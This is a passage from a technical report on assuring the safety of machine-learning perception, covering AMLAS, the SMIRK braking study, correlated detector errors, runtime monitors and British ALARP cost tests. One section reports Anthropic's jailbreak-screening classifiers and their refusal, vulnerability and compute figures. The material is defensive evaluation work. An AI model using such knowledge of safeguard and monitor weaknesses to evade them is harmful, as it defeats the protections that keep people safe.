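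For a new technology there may be no relevant good practice. Decisions about risk depend more on who makes them when practice is less settled. HSE expects the employer in this situation to follow existing practice where it applies, ask what more could reduce the risk, and compare each further measure with the sacrifice it involves. Experienced people can often make that comparison by judgement, and HSE uses formal cost-benefit analysis when the answer is unclear.

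### What can serve as good practice for a trained model

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that machine learning has "no established practice for safety" and that designs vary considerably. Older software standards assume that a programmer follows a written specification, so they give little guidance on how to choose training images or when to stop training.

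Paterson and colleagues, who work at the University of York, offer a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, which a team carries out alongside development and repeats when a later stage exposes a problem. Each stage leaves records and a written argument that uses them:

| Stage | What the team does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Defines the component's job, its surroundings and the safety requirements it must meet | Descriptions of the system, environment and component; the requirements |
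| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | The targets; results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Specifies and collects relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Data requirements and their justification; three separate data sets; a log of how the team made them |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | Development log; internal test results |
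| 5. Verification | Has people outside the development team test the model on data it has never met | Test results; justification of the test data |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model on the real hardware and plans how to monitor it | Log of assumptions; integration test results |

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis and a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer. In the cancer project, the team discovered only during deployment that the tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so they went back to the hazard analysis behind stage 1. Paterson and colleagues designed the method mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before entering service, a description that fits the people detector but not a large language model.

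Standards bodies have also published documents on AI safety. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification" on AI in road vehicles. ISO uses this form when an industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready. Earlier that year, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469. Technical reports contain information but no requirements, so the two bodies' joint committee began work on a follow-up specification, TS 22440.

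The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024 and consulted on more formal specifications from November 2025. Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, began joint work in 2019 on a process standard for aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024 as a directive that binds the ministry's own teams. The UK's nuclear regulator and its American and Canadian counterparts set out shared considerations for AI in September 2024, but these are not an approved method.

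These documents vary greatly in how binding they are. Defence projects must follow a directive, but nobody is required to follow a technical report, and a draft may change before publication. A safety case that cites one of these documents should state its edition and status and, if it was written for cars or aircraft, explain why it suits a vehicle on a military base.

### Following a process and showing low risk

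A team can complete every stage of AMLAS and still build a dangerous detector. In the first stage, the team assumes that earlier safety work has identified the right requirements. If that work allowed too many misses, the later stages would produce thorough evidence that the detector meets an unsafe requirement.

Paterson and colleagues work through an example in which a car must recognise stop signs. They explain how to derive the target from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful driver, and an estimate of how many signs the car will meet, allowing for the several images it gets of each. They then require the detector to find a sign in 95 per cent of images within 80 metres and to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of images. They don't show the calculation behind either figure. At ten images a second, a detector that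 just met the second limit would report about six non-existent signs a minute. The example leaves out the later software that would determine whether the car brakes for them.

They next convert these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Because this score is an average over many thresholds, the team must show separately that a detector scoring 0.90 meets the original limits. Paterson and colleagues ask for that justification and include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements among their open questions.

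Process evidence makes other evidence easier to trust. For example, a record that nobody trained on the test images gives a reviewer a reason to believe the test score. Process evidence also shows where to look after a failure. But because it only covers how the team worked, the makers still need test results and a risk calculation to support a claim about how often people will get hurt.

### What shows that someone is qualified

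Bloomfield and colleagues ask for SQEP with experience of machine learning and autonomy to consider the controls. A list of names and job titles would be thin evidence of that. For the detector on the base, a reviewer could look for the following:

| Evidence | Weak form | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | A degree in computer science | Training in both safety analysis and machine learning, across the panel |
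| Experience with the model type | Years spent on software | Work on camera-based detectors, including ones that failed in use |
| Independence | A colleague from the development team | Someone who did not build the detector and does not report to its manager |
| Records of challenge | Minutes that say the panel agreed | Each objection, who raised it, the reply, and what changed |

The records matter most, because the other three rows show only that the panel could have found a problem. If an expert panel met for a day and its minutes contain no objections, either the design was unusually good or the panel did not question it closely.

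A panel needs expertise in both machine learning and safety engineering because the two fields use the same words differently. Developers count a detection as a false positive if the box the detector draws overlaps the true box too little. A safety engineer is likely to read "false positive" as braking for nothing, but the detector may have found a real person and drawn the box badly, in which case braking is correct. The opposite mistake is to assume that a filter that removes false positives improves safety, without checking which detections of real people it also removes.

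Specialists in the setting where the system will be used can be just as necessary. In the sepsis project, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to jointly define unsafe treatment before anyone could write a requirement for the model.

### The SMIRK pedestrian-braking study

One published safety case shows both good practice and expert review for a detector much like the one on the base. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe an emergency braking system that they built with several Swedish companies and ran in a driving simulator. They applied AMLAS in full and released the code, the data and the 34 documents the method requires.

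SMIRK assists a human driver on country roads. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the software passes a camera image to a trained detector, YOLOv5. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, called an autoencoder, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The autoencoder compresses a picture and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar objects badly, so a large error suggests that the object is something new. If the object passes this check and a few common-sense rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

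The team kept the conditions very easy. The simulated car drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Ecosyste.ms' *smirk*, a catalogue page that reproduces the project's own description, adds that the safety case covers only problems specific to machine learning. It assumes that everything else complies with ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, and forbids use in a real vehicle.

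#### Where the targets came from

At a workshop, all the partner organisations identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something other than a pedestrian, which could be fatal too, and the driver could do almost nothing to prevent it.

The team used these to write two general requirements for the pedestrian-recognition component: it must recognise pedestrians whenever the radar gives the four-second warning, and reject objects unlike the training data. Six performance requirements and four robustness requirements make these more specific. Within 80 metres, the component must identify pedestrians with 93 per cent accuracy, produce no more than one false positive per 1,000 images, and place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. Within 50 metres, it may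 miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, it may miss a person at most once. It must process at least ten images a second. The robustness requirements are that the component meets these limits throughout the permitted conditions, whatever the person's upright pose, size or appearance.

Borg and colleagues report that they adapted their performance requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings. The 93 per cent comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research on neural networks inspired the limits on misses and false positives. The four-second warning also came from an older system, but the team checked it against braking distances. At 70 kilometres an hour the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range.

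Nobody derived the 93 per cent target for SMIRK from a tolerable number of injuries, whereas Pai worked back from an aviation objective. The team validated the figure in a feasibility study and then in system tests, which showed that SMIRK could reach the target and brake in the scenarios they ran. To show that missing 7 per cent of nearby pedestrians was acceptable, they would also have needed to estimate how often pedestrians cross in front of such cars, how often the driver brakes anyway, and how the misses cluster.

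#### Two inspections

The team held two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and one of the data requirements, of a kind that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. The reviewers worked in automotive research at the partner organisations, and each received a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise. They first read the document alone and noted problems. Two weeks later they met, compared their findings and went through the whole text. The lead authors then revised it, and the reviewers who had raised each problem checked the correction.

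Team members first read alone and made separate lists of defects, so they could use the overlap to estimate how many defects remained, as with the two contractors' hazards. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, such an estimate helps a team decide whether to inspect the document again. Borg and colleagues used it to judge how much work remained, but their paper gives neither the estimate nor the number of problems found. Readers therefore can't tell whether the inspections ended because few defects remained or because the team had to keep to its schedule.

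When reviewers inspected the system requirements, they noticed that nothing required the component to recognise people of every size and appearance, so the team added two robustness requirements, the second of which turned out to be important.

#### The test results

The simulator supplied eight human figures and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes. The team trained the networks on three of the figures, used two for internal tests and kept three for the final verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification, on 208,884 images. The table gives the results for the detector alone and with the check for unfamiliar objects:

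| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written; 3% in the tests | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives, so the component needed the check to meet its requirements. The check rejected every plain shape but also many people, so misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. In the internal tests, which used different human figures, misses had risen only from 173 to 193.

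The verification team concluded that the component met every requirement, but it met the one in the last row only under a looser limit. The written requirement allows 1 per cent of sequences to fail, the tests allowed 3 per cent, and the complete component failed in 2.3 per cent. Borg and colleagues do not explain the change.

A larger problem is that the complete component missed the construction worker in roughly 9 per cent of the images of him within 50 metres, which is above the 7 per cent limit. Of the 2,762 misses the check added, all within that range, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. The three figures followed the same routes, so each accounts for about 29,000 of the images of people at that range. The probable cause is that the training images showed only people in casual and business clothes, so the check treated a man in working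 clothes as a strange object.

The check's policy makes this worse, because once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. Wrongly rejecting a road worker once could stop the car from braking for him at all.

Borg and colleagues published the counts that reveal the problem but do not remark on it. They describe children as the most troublesome group and show that the component meets its limits for them. The log of known errors mentions children, partly hidden people and the poor close-range performance of the check, which the team switched off for objects nearer than 10 metres. The reviewers had asked for recognition regardless of appearance, and the verification data contained a clear failure, but the pooled figure of 3.2 per cent was well within a limit that nobody had derived from risk.

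#### Tests of the whole car

The team then drove the simulated car through 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. Another 13 scenarios had a plain shape instead of a pedestrian. The team also repeated the scenarios with small random changes. The car braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, the person was 15 metres ahead at the start, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the collision. In the other, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at 15.99 metres per second after starting at 16. Both counted as passes because the test required only that the car start to brake. That criterion is fair when a collision is unavoidable, but the second result needed investigating.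 The car and the person were closing at about 19 metres per second, which left about a second for braking, and hard braking should slow a car by several metres per second in that time.

The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and the car braked for him each time, as it did in the four repeats. If those were eight independent trials, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than 31 per cent.

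### How far to trust expert judgement

SMIRK's reviewers were competent and used a respected method, but they still accepted a case with a visible fault. Older studies suggest that this is not unusual. In the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke of MIT asked seven prominent engineers to predict how high an embankment could be raised before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been well judged and the errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. However, the engineers were all judging the same embankment, so something unusual about the site may have misled them all.

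Experts also disagree with one another. Caseley and colleagues compared two defence contractors and found that they rated the severity of about a third of their shared hazards differently. A project with only one panel would not have discovered this disagreement and would have based every later decision about controls on that panel's ratings.

Independent review is the usual remedy. SMIRK had some, since a separate company tested the model. But the inspectors came from the organisations building the system, and three of the paper's authors decided that two of the final tests had passed. Outsiders help most if they see the detailed results before they hear the team's conclusion. A reviewer given SMIRK's misses sorted by figure, without commentary, would probably have asked about the construction worker within minutes.

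Structured elicitation tests the experts themselves. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, each expert first gives ranges for answers the organisers already know. Experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow then get more weight on the real question. The makers on the base could ask each panel member to predict the detector's miss rate in ten conditions before running the tests. If someone's ranges should contain the measured rate nine times in ten, but only four of the ten do, the panel has good reason to discount that person's confidence elsewhere. However, skill at predicting misses may not extend to rare accidents, for which there are few known answers to practise on.

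Keeping disagreements on record also helps. If one assessor rates a hazard negligible and another catastrophic, a compromise rating of "moderate" represents neither view and hides why they disagree. The safety case could instead list the minority view as a defeater and name the person who holds it, so that the accountable person has to answer it or accept it openly.

People may not want to be named in a safety case. Borg and colleagues' industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. The team accepts that this weakens the study. In a real safety case, omitting that record would also remove much of the evidence that qualified people had made the judgements, so a project needs to settle who is liable before the review begins.

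## Measuring what a control gains and costs

To decide whether to fit a lamp for dusk, the makers need to know how much risk it removes and what it costs. ER7 requires both. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that extra components can add uncertainty, and that long simulations may be expensive and add little confidence.

### What to record

Using the earlier estimate that the lamp halves the misses at dusk, the makers of the vehicle on the base could record the following:

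| Entry | For the lamp |
|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.31 injuries a year, including 0.20 at dusk |
| Risk with the control | 0.21 injuries a year |
| Uncertainty in the difference | A reduction of 0.10, with a 95 per cent range of 0.03 to 0.17 |
| Money | Price, fitting, repairs and new tests |
| Delay | No change in response time |
| Computing | None |
| Lost availability | No evening trips while the lamp is broken |
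| New failures | Dazzled drivers; a photocell that no longer detects nightfall |

The range comes from a test. Suppose the makers place a dummy in 1,000 positions on the road at dusk and drive towards each one twice, first with the lamp off and then with it on. The detector misses the dummy 20 times without the lamp and 10 times with it. With the lamp on, it detects the dummy in 12 of the positions it had missed, but misses it in two where it had detected it before, perhaps because the light reflects off a wet road. From these results, the true reduction is estimated at between 3 and 17 misses per 1,000. If 20 people step out at dusk each year and each miss has a 50 per cent chance of causing an injury, the lamp would prevent 0.03 to 0.17 injuries a year. The uncertainty is wider than this range, because the number of people and the chance of injury are also estimates.

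If the makers had used 1,000 different positions for the second run, the range would have been −1 to 21, and they could not have shown that the lamp helps. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes the same approach for monitors in simulation. Researchers replay identical scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and the times it intervened needlessly.

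A slower response is a drawback that also increases risk. If a second model adds 0.2 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 8 metres per second covers another 1.6 metres before it brakes. If a person is 10 metres ahead, the deceleration needed to stop in time rises from 4.2 to 5.3 m/s². The makers should therefore include the delay when they calculate the risk with the control in place.

### Two detectors that fail together

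Suppose the makers add a second detector, and the vehicle brakes if either one reports a person. In some difficult condition each detector misses 15 per cent of people. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent of the time. In general, for two detectors with the same miss rate $p$,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 6.4 per cent, so both detectors miss 8.6 per cent of people, nearly four times as many as independence would suggest.

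The error from assuming independence grows as failures become rarer. If two detectors each miss one person in 50 and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same person 25 times as often as they would if the misses were independent. If each misses one in 1,000, the factor is 500.

The second detector also raises false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first, and the correlation between the two detectors is 0.5 for both misses and false alarms, it would prevent about 0.13 injuries a year on the base and cause about 0.02 through needless braking. The net reduction is about the same as the lamp's. The makers could avoid the extra false alarms by having the vehicle brake only when both detectors report a person, but in the difficult condition it would then miss 21 per cent of people, compared with 15 per cent with one detector.

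#### Measured correlations

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise either handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. Changing a network's design or starting values hardly affected the correlation between their errors. Training the two on separate images reduced the correlation from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, and from about 0.73 to 0.65 for photographs.

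However, the networks that learned from separate images were also less accurate. Putting their results into the formula gives a joint error of about 6.5 per cent for letters, whether or not the networks shared images. For photographs, the joint error rises from 22 per cent with shared images to 26 per cent with separate ones. A lower correlation therefore doesn't help if the individual models get worse. Similarly, when Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks specifically to make unrelated errors, the average correlation fell to zero, but each network performed worse.

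They also calculated how correlation between two systems' errors affects the amount of testing needed. In their most favourable scenario, showing directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent systems would need about 52 million, because each could meet a much looser limit on errors. A correlation of 0.01 would raise that to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough for 52 million images to suffice would take about as many images as testing the whole system directly.

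More recent detectors also share many errors. Nagao and Machida (2026) tested combinations of seven detectors in a driving simulator in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. YOLOv8n alone scored 80.6 per cent when phantom objects counted as errors. With a second detector of a different design, at least one of the two was right in 90.4 per cent of cases, and both were right in 72.5 per cent. If the two had equal error rates, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between their errors. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for two versions of YOLO and 0.2 for FCOS and SSD, which differ more in design.

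For language models, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between five models on 500 calculation problems. The next table applies the measured correlations to two detectors that each miss 15 per cent:

| Systems | Source | Correlation | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent detectors | None | 0 | 2.3% |
| Pairs of object detectors | Nagao and Machida | 0.2 to 0.7 | 4.8% to 11.2% |
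| Small image classifiers | Gottschalk and colleagues | 0.57 to 0.74 | 9.5% to 11.7% |
| Language models on calculations | *The ORCA Benchmark* | 0.38 to 0.65 | 7.1% to 10.5% |

None of these values applies directly to the detector on the base. The makers would have to run both of their own detectors on the same people and count how often both miss the same person.

Some published figures on correlated errors don't belong in the formula because they don't measure how often models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the one-third expected from random guessing. That figure doesn't include how often both were wrong. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came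 from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the sizes of three language models' forecasting errors, but this doesn't measure whether each forecast failed.

#### When voting doesn't help

The chance that at least one model is right is only an upper limit on what a combination can achieve, because the system also has to select which model's output to use. Nagao and Machida gave one detector images from up to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart. With all five, at least one result was right in 90.3 per cent of cases. But mean average precision was at most 0.387 under any of the three voting rules they used, compared with 0.522 for the central camera alone. The side cameras had a poorer view of the objects in the central camera's image.

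*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a similar gap. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent, so the vote did worse than that model alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

Choosing dissimilar models can slightly reduce errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could shorten the responses of pairs of models when it processed them together, and used the results to select groups of five models from 38. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability.

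### A monitor's catches and false alarms

Now suppose the makers keep one detector and add a monitor. The detector misses 10 per cent of people. The monitor flags 80 per cent of those misses, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the detector's correct outputs. Out of 1,000 demands:

| | Monitor raises a flag | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the person | 80 | 20 |
| Detector is correct | 45 | 855 |

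The control cuts misses from 10 per cent of demands to 2 per cent, but it intervenes needlessly in 4.5 per cent. That 4.5 per cent covers only occasions when someone steps out. The vehicle on the base also meets 10,000 stretches of empty road a year, and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of them would add 500 stops.

A flag prevents an injury only if it comes early enough, the vehicle has a safe response available, and that response works. If one flag in ten comes too late to stop the vehicle, the monitor prevents harm from 72 of the 100 misses instead of 80, leaving 2.8 per cent of demands unprotected. Stopping must also not create an equal danger.

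The figure of 80 per cent could also hide a serious weakness, because a monitor might catch nearly every miss of a distant person but few misses of people close to the vehicle. Burton therefore measures a monitor by the share of errors it catches in each hazardous class. He notes that some kinds of miss may have no effective monitor, whereas later software can often filter out occasional false alarms. Because of this difference, developers can tune the detector to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

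### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that keep a monitor's benefits and costs apart. They give the system one score for safety and another for progress with its task, then compare its performance with and without the monitor:

- Safety gain is the improvement in the safety score when the monitor is added.
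- Residual hazard is the gap in safety that remains between the monitored system and one whose component makes no errors.
- Availability cost is the loss in the task score caused by the monitor.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. If each miss counts as one unit of hazard and each needless intervention as one unit of lost service, the monitor in the example has a safety gain of 0.08, a residual hazard of 0.02 and an availability cost of 0.045.

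The choice of scores can completely change the conclusion about a control. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, running the scenario 53 times with different faults in the camera image. A monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or the detector's boxes changed implausibly from one image to the next.

| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
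|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured image by image, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors and wrongly rejected only 6.5 per cent of images. On the road, it prevented half the accidents but reduced availability by 80 per cent. Availability fell so much partly because any flag ended the trip, so a single false alarm early in a run eliminated all the driving time that would have followed. The safety result is uncertain because the figures correspond to only about eight accidents, four of which the monitor prevented.

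A monitor can even reduce safety. In another of their experiments, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and the monitor could reject the detector's suggestions. When it rejected every suggestion, including good ones, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was, and the safety gain was sometimes negative.

### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar objects, which wrongly rejected the construction worker, was one such monitor. Because a component can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one, developers also build monitors that look for signs of error in the component's behaviour.

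Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three simple monitors for a detector that finds runways in images taken from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits set for the system. The second compared the image's brightness, colour saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. The third compared the detector's internal values with those from earlier correct detections. The detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images.

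The last column of the table shows how many errors a monitor would catch on average by rejecting the same number of images at random:

| Monitor | Errors caught, as a share of all images | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Detector's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

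The first two monitors did hardly better than chance. The third caught almost as many errors while reducing availability less than half as much. The comparison with chance is worth including in any trade-off record, because a monitor can improve safety just by rejecting many inputs. One monitor that Guerin and colleagues tested on photographs with altered brightness caught 7.4 per cent of errors, the same as random rejection would have.

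Dario and colleagues then added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. With light noise, the detector was wrong in 31.9 per cent of images. The monitor for unfamiliar images caught all of these errors, but it also rejected almost every image the detector got right. The monitor of internal values caught only about an eighth of the errors. With moderate frosted blur, each of these two monitors caught only about a sixth of the errors.

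An out-of-distribution monitor is therefore most useful where unusual conditions are rare and the system can safely stop working during them. It cannot replace a monitor for errors in ordinary conditions. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use. Basing a monitor on internal values does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used simple probes to read language models' verdicts on factual claims from their internal values. Errors correlated across models at about 0.28 for one type of probe and 0.25 for the models' own answers.

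### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published figures on how much protection its misuse classifiers add, how much service is lost and how much extra computing they require. These classifiers are separate models that screen conversations for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make Claude give harmful help it would normally refuse.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary of the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests fell to 4.4 per cent.

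*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares a newer version of the classifiers with the previous generation. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the newer version in a shadow deployment on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, where it processed real queries without affecting the replies.

| | Previous generation | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 test queries | 0.01871 | 0.00505 |
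| Live queries refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | 100% | 3.5% |

Testers found one serious vulnerability for every 198,000 queries, compared with one for every 53,000 before. This rate depends on the testers' skill and is not comparable with the 4.4 per cent for the first version. The refusal rate may overstate the loss of availability, because it includes any harmful queries that the system was right to refuse.

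A record must name its baseline, because the computing figures use different ones. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1 per cent additional computation, relative to running the model itself. This is consistent with the figure in the table, since 3.5 per cent of the first version's 23.7 per cent is 0.8 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports a 40-fold reduction, relative to an intermediate design that used more computation than the previous generation.

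Most of the compute saving comes from using two stages. A low-compute probe of Claude's internal activations screens all traffic, and a more powerful classifier examines only the suspicious exchanges. The classifier cannot catch an attack that the probe misses, so its accuracy when tested alone would overstate its contribution.

### Combining controls

Gains also shrink when two controls prevent the same failures. Suppose a lamp and a thermal camera would each halve the 0.20 injuries a year at dusk. If they protect the same people, fitting both prevents 0.10 injuries a year, no more than either one alone. If they protect entirely different people, fitting both prevents all 0.20. If their effects are independent, fitting both prevents 0.15. Testing each control separately cannot show which of these is true.

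In the runway experiment, the three monitors caught 12.7 per cent when their separate results are added up, but only 9.7 per cent when they ran together. The order in which the makers add them also affects how much each appears to contribute:

| Step | Extra errors caught | Extra correct outputs rejected | Rejected per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 1.7 |
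| Add operating limits | 3.4% | 13.7% | 4.0 |
| Add unfamiliar images | 2.3% | 10.8% | 4.7 |

Alone, the monitor for unfamiliar images caught 4.1 per cent. Each trade-off record should therefore state which other controls were already in place.

Controls can also work against each other. With a lower detection threshold, the detector finds more people, but its bounding boxes appear and disappear more often. A monitor that stops the vehicle when boxes change suddenly would then raise more false alarms.

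To compare combinations, the makers need to run them on the same scenarios and measure the same harm. They can then discard any combination that another matches or beats on risk and every cost. The runway results rule out using only the monitors for operating limits and unfamiliar images, because replacing the monitor for unfamiliar images with the one for internal values leaves the hazard at 12.7 per cent and reduces the availability cost from 27.5 to 20.3 per cent.

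For the remaining combinations, the makers can compare what each further control adds with what it costs, as the ALARP test requires. They cannot test every combination, because the 11 candidate controls for the dusk problem allow 2,048 of them. They could start with the best single control and test each of the others on top of it, but this may miss controls that work only as a pair. For example, a separate model for low light and a reliable switch to turn it on achieve nothing without each other.

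## When a control may be left out on grounds of cost

The British test for leaving out a safety measure comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a mine. HSE still treats this as the key case. Lord Justice Asquith described the owner weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

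In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company rejects any measure that costs more than it is worth. Under Edwards, the company may have to pay for it anyway. Burke (2017) points out in *ALARP*, a talk to safety engineers, that the Health and Safety at Work Act also requires an accused employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

### The inequality and what goes into it

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, written for its inspectors, turns the test into a ratio. The makers may treat a control as not worth fitting if

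$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}} > \text{disproportion factor}$$

If the factor is 3 and a control would prevent £10,000 worth of harm, they must fit it unless it costs more than £30,000. HSE limits what they may put on each side:

| | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Installation, operation, training and maintenance; a shutdown needed only to fit the control; lasting loss of output | Costs that fall on other people; features the control doesn't need; the company's inability to pay |
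| Benefit | Deaths, injuries and ill health prevented among workers and the public; evacuations and emergency call-outs avoided | Most savings to the company, which it subtracts from the cost instead |

For the vehicle on the base, the cost of a second detector would include extra computing hardware, new tests and any trips lost to false alarms.

Whether the makers subtract savings from the cost or add them to the benefit can change whether they may leave a control out. Suppose a control costs £100,000, prevents £25,000 worth of injuries and saves £20,000 in repairs. Subtracting the savings from the cost gives a ratio of 80 to 25, or 3.2, so with a factor of 3 the makers may leave the control out. If they added the savings to the benefit, the ratio would be 2.2 and they would have to fit it.

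To express harm in pounds, analysts need a value for preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, values a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. An injury that keeps someone off work for at least seven days is valued at £45,600, and a lesser one at £1,300. Because these values are uncertain, HSE recommends checking whether changing them changes the result.

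### How the factor rises with risk

In the same case, Lord Justice Tucker said that cost carries less weight as the risk grows. HSE concludes that the factor should rise with the risk, but it has no formula for this and expects companies to argue for the figure they use. It does record rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Other organisations use different ranges. The engineering consultancy Arup collected these in *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for Britain's rail regulator and Network Rail, which runs most of the track.

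| User | Factor |
|---|---|
| HSE's nuclear inspectors, risks to workers | Up to 3 |
| HSE's nuclear inspectors, low risks to the public | 2 |
| HSE's nuclear inspectors, high risks to the public | 10 |
| A British high-speed railway | 3 |
| A Canadian main-line railway | 3 to 8 |
| A British energy company | 1 to 100 |

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, covered major chemical hazards and described a factor that rises from 1 for the lowest risks in the tolerable range to perhaps 10 near the top. The factor does not apply above that range.

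The choice of factor can greatly change how much a company must spend. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each year. Eliminating that risk is worth £9,283 over the plant's 25-year life, at 2003 values. With a factor of 3, the company would have to spend up to £28,000, and with a factor of 10, up to £93,000. HSE leans towards the higher figure because so many people could die at once.

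### Derailment in the Connaught Tunnel

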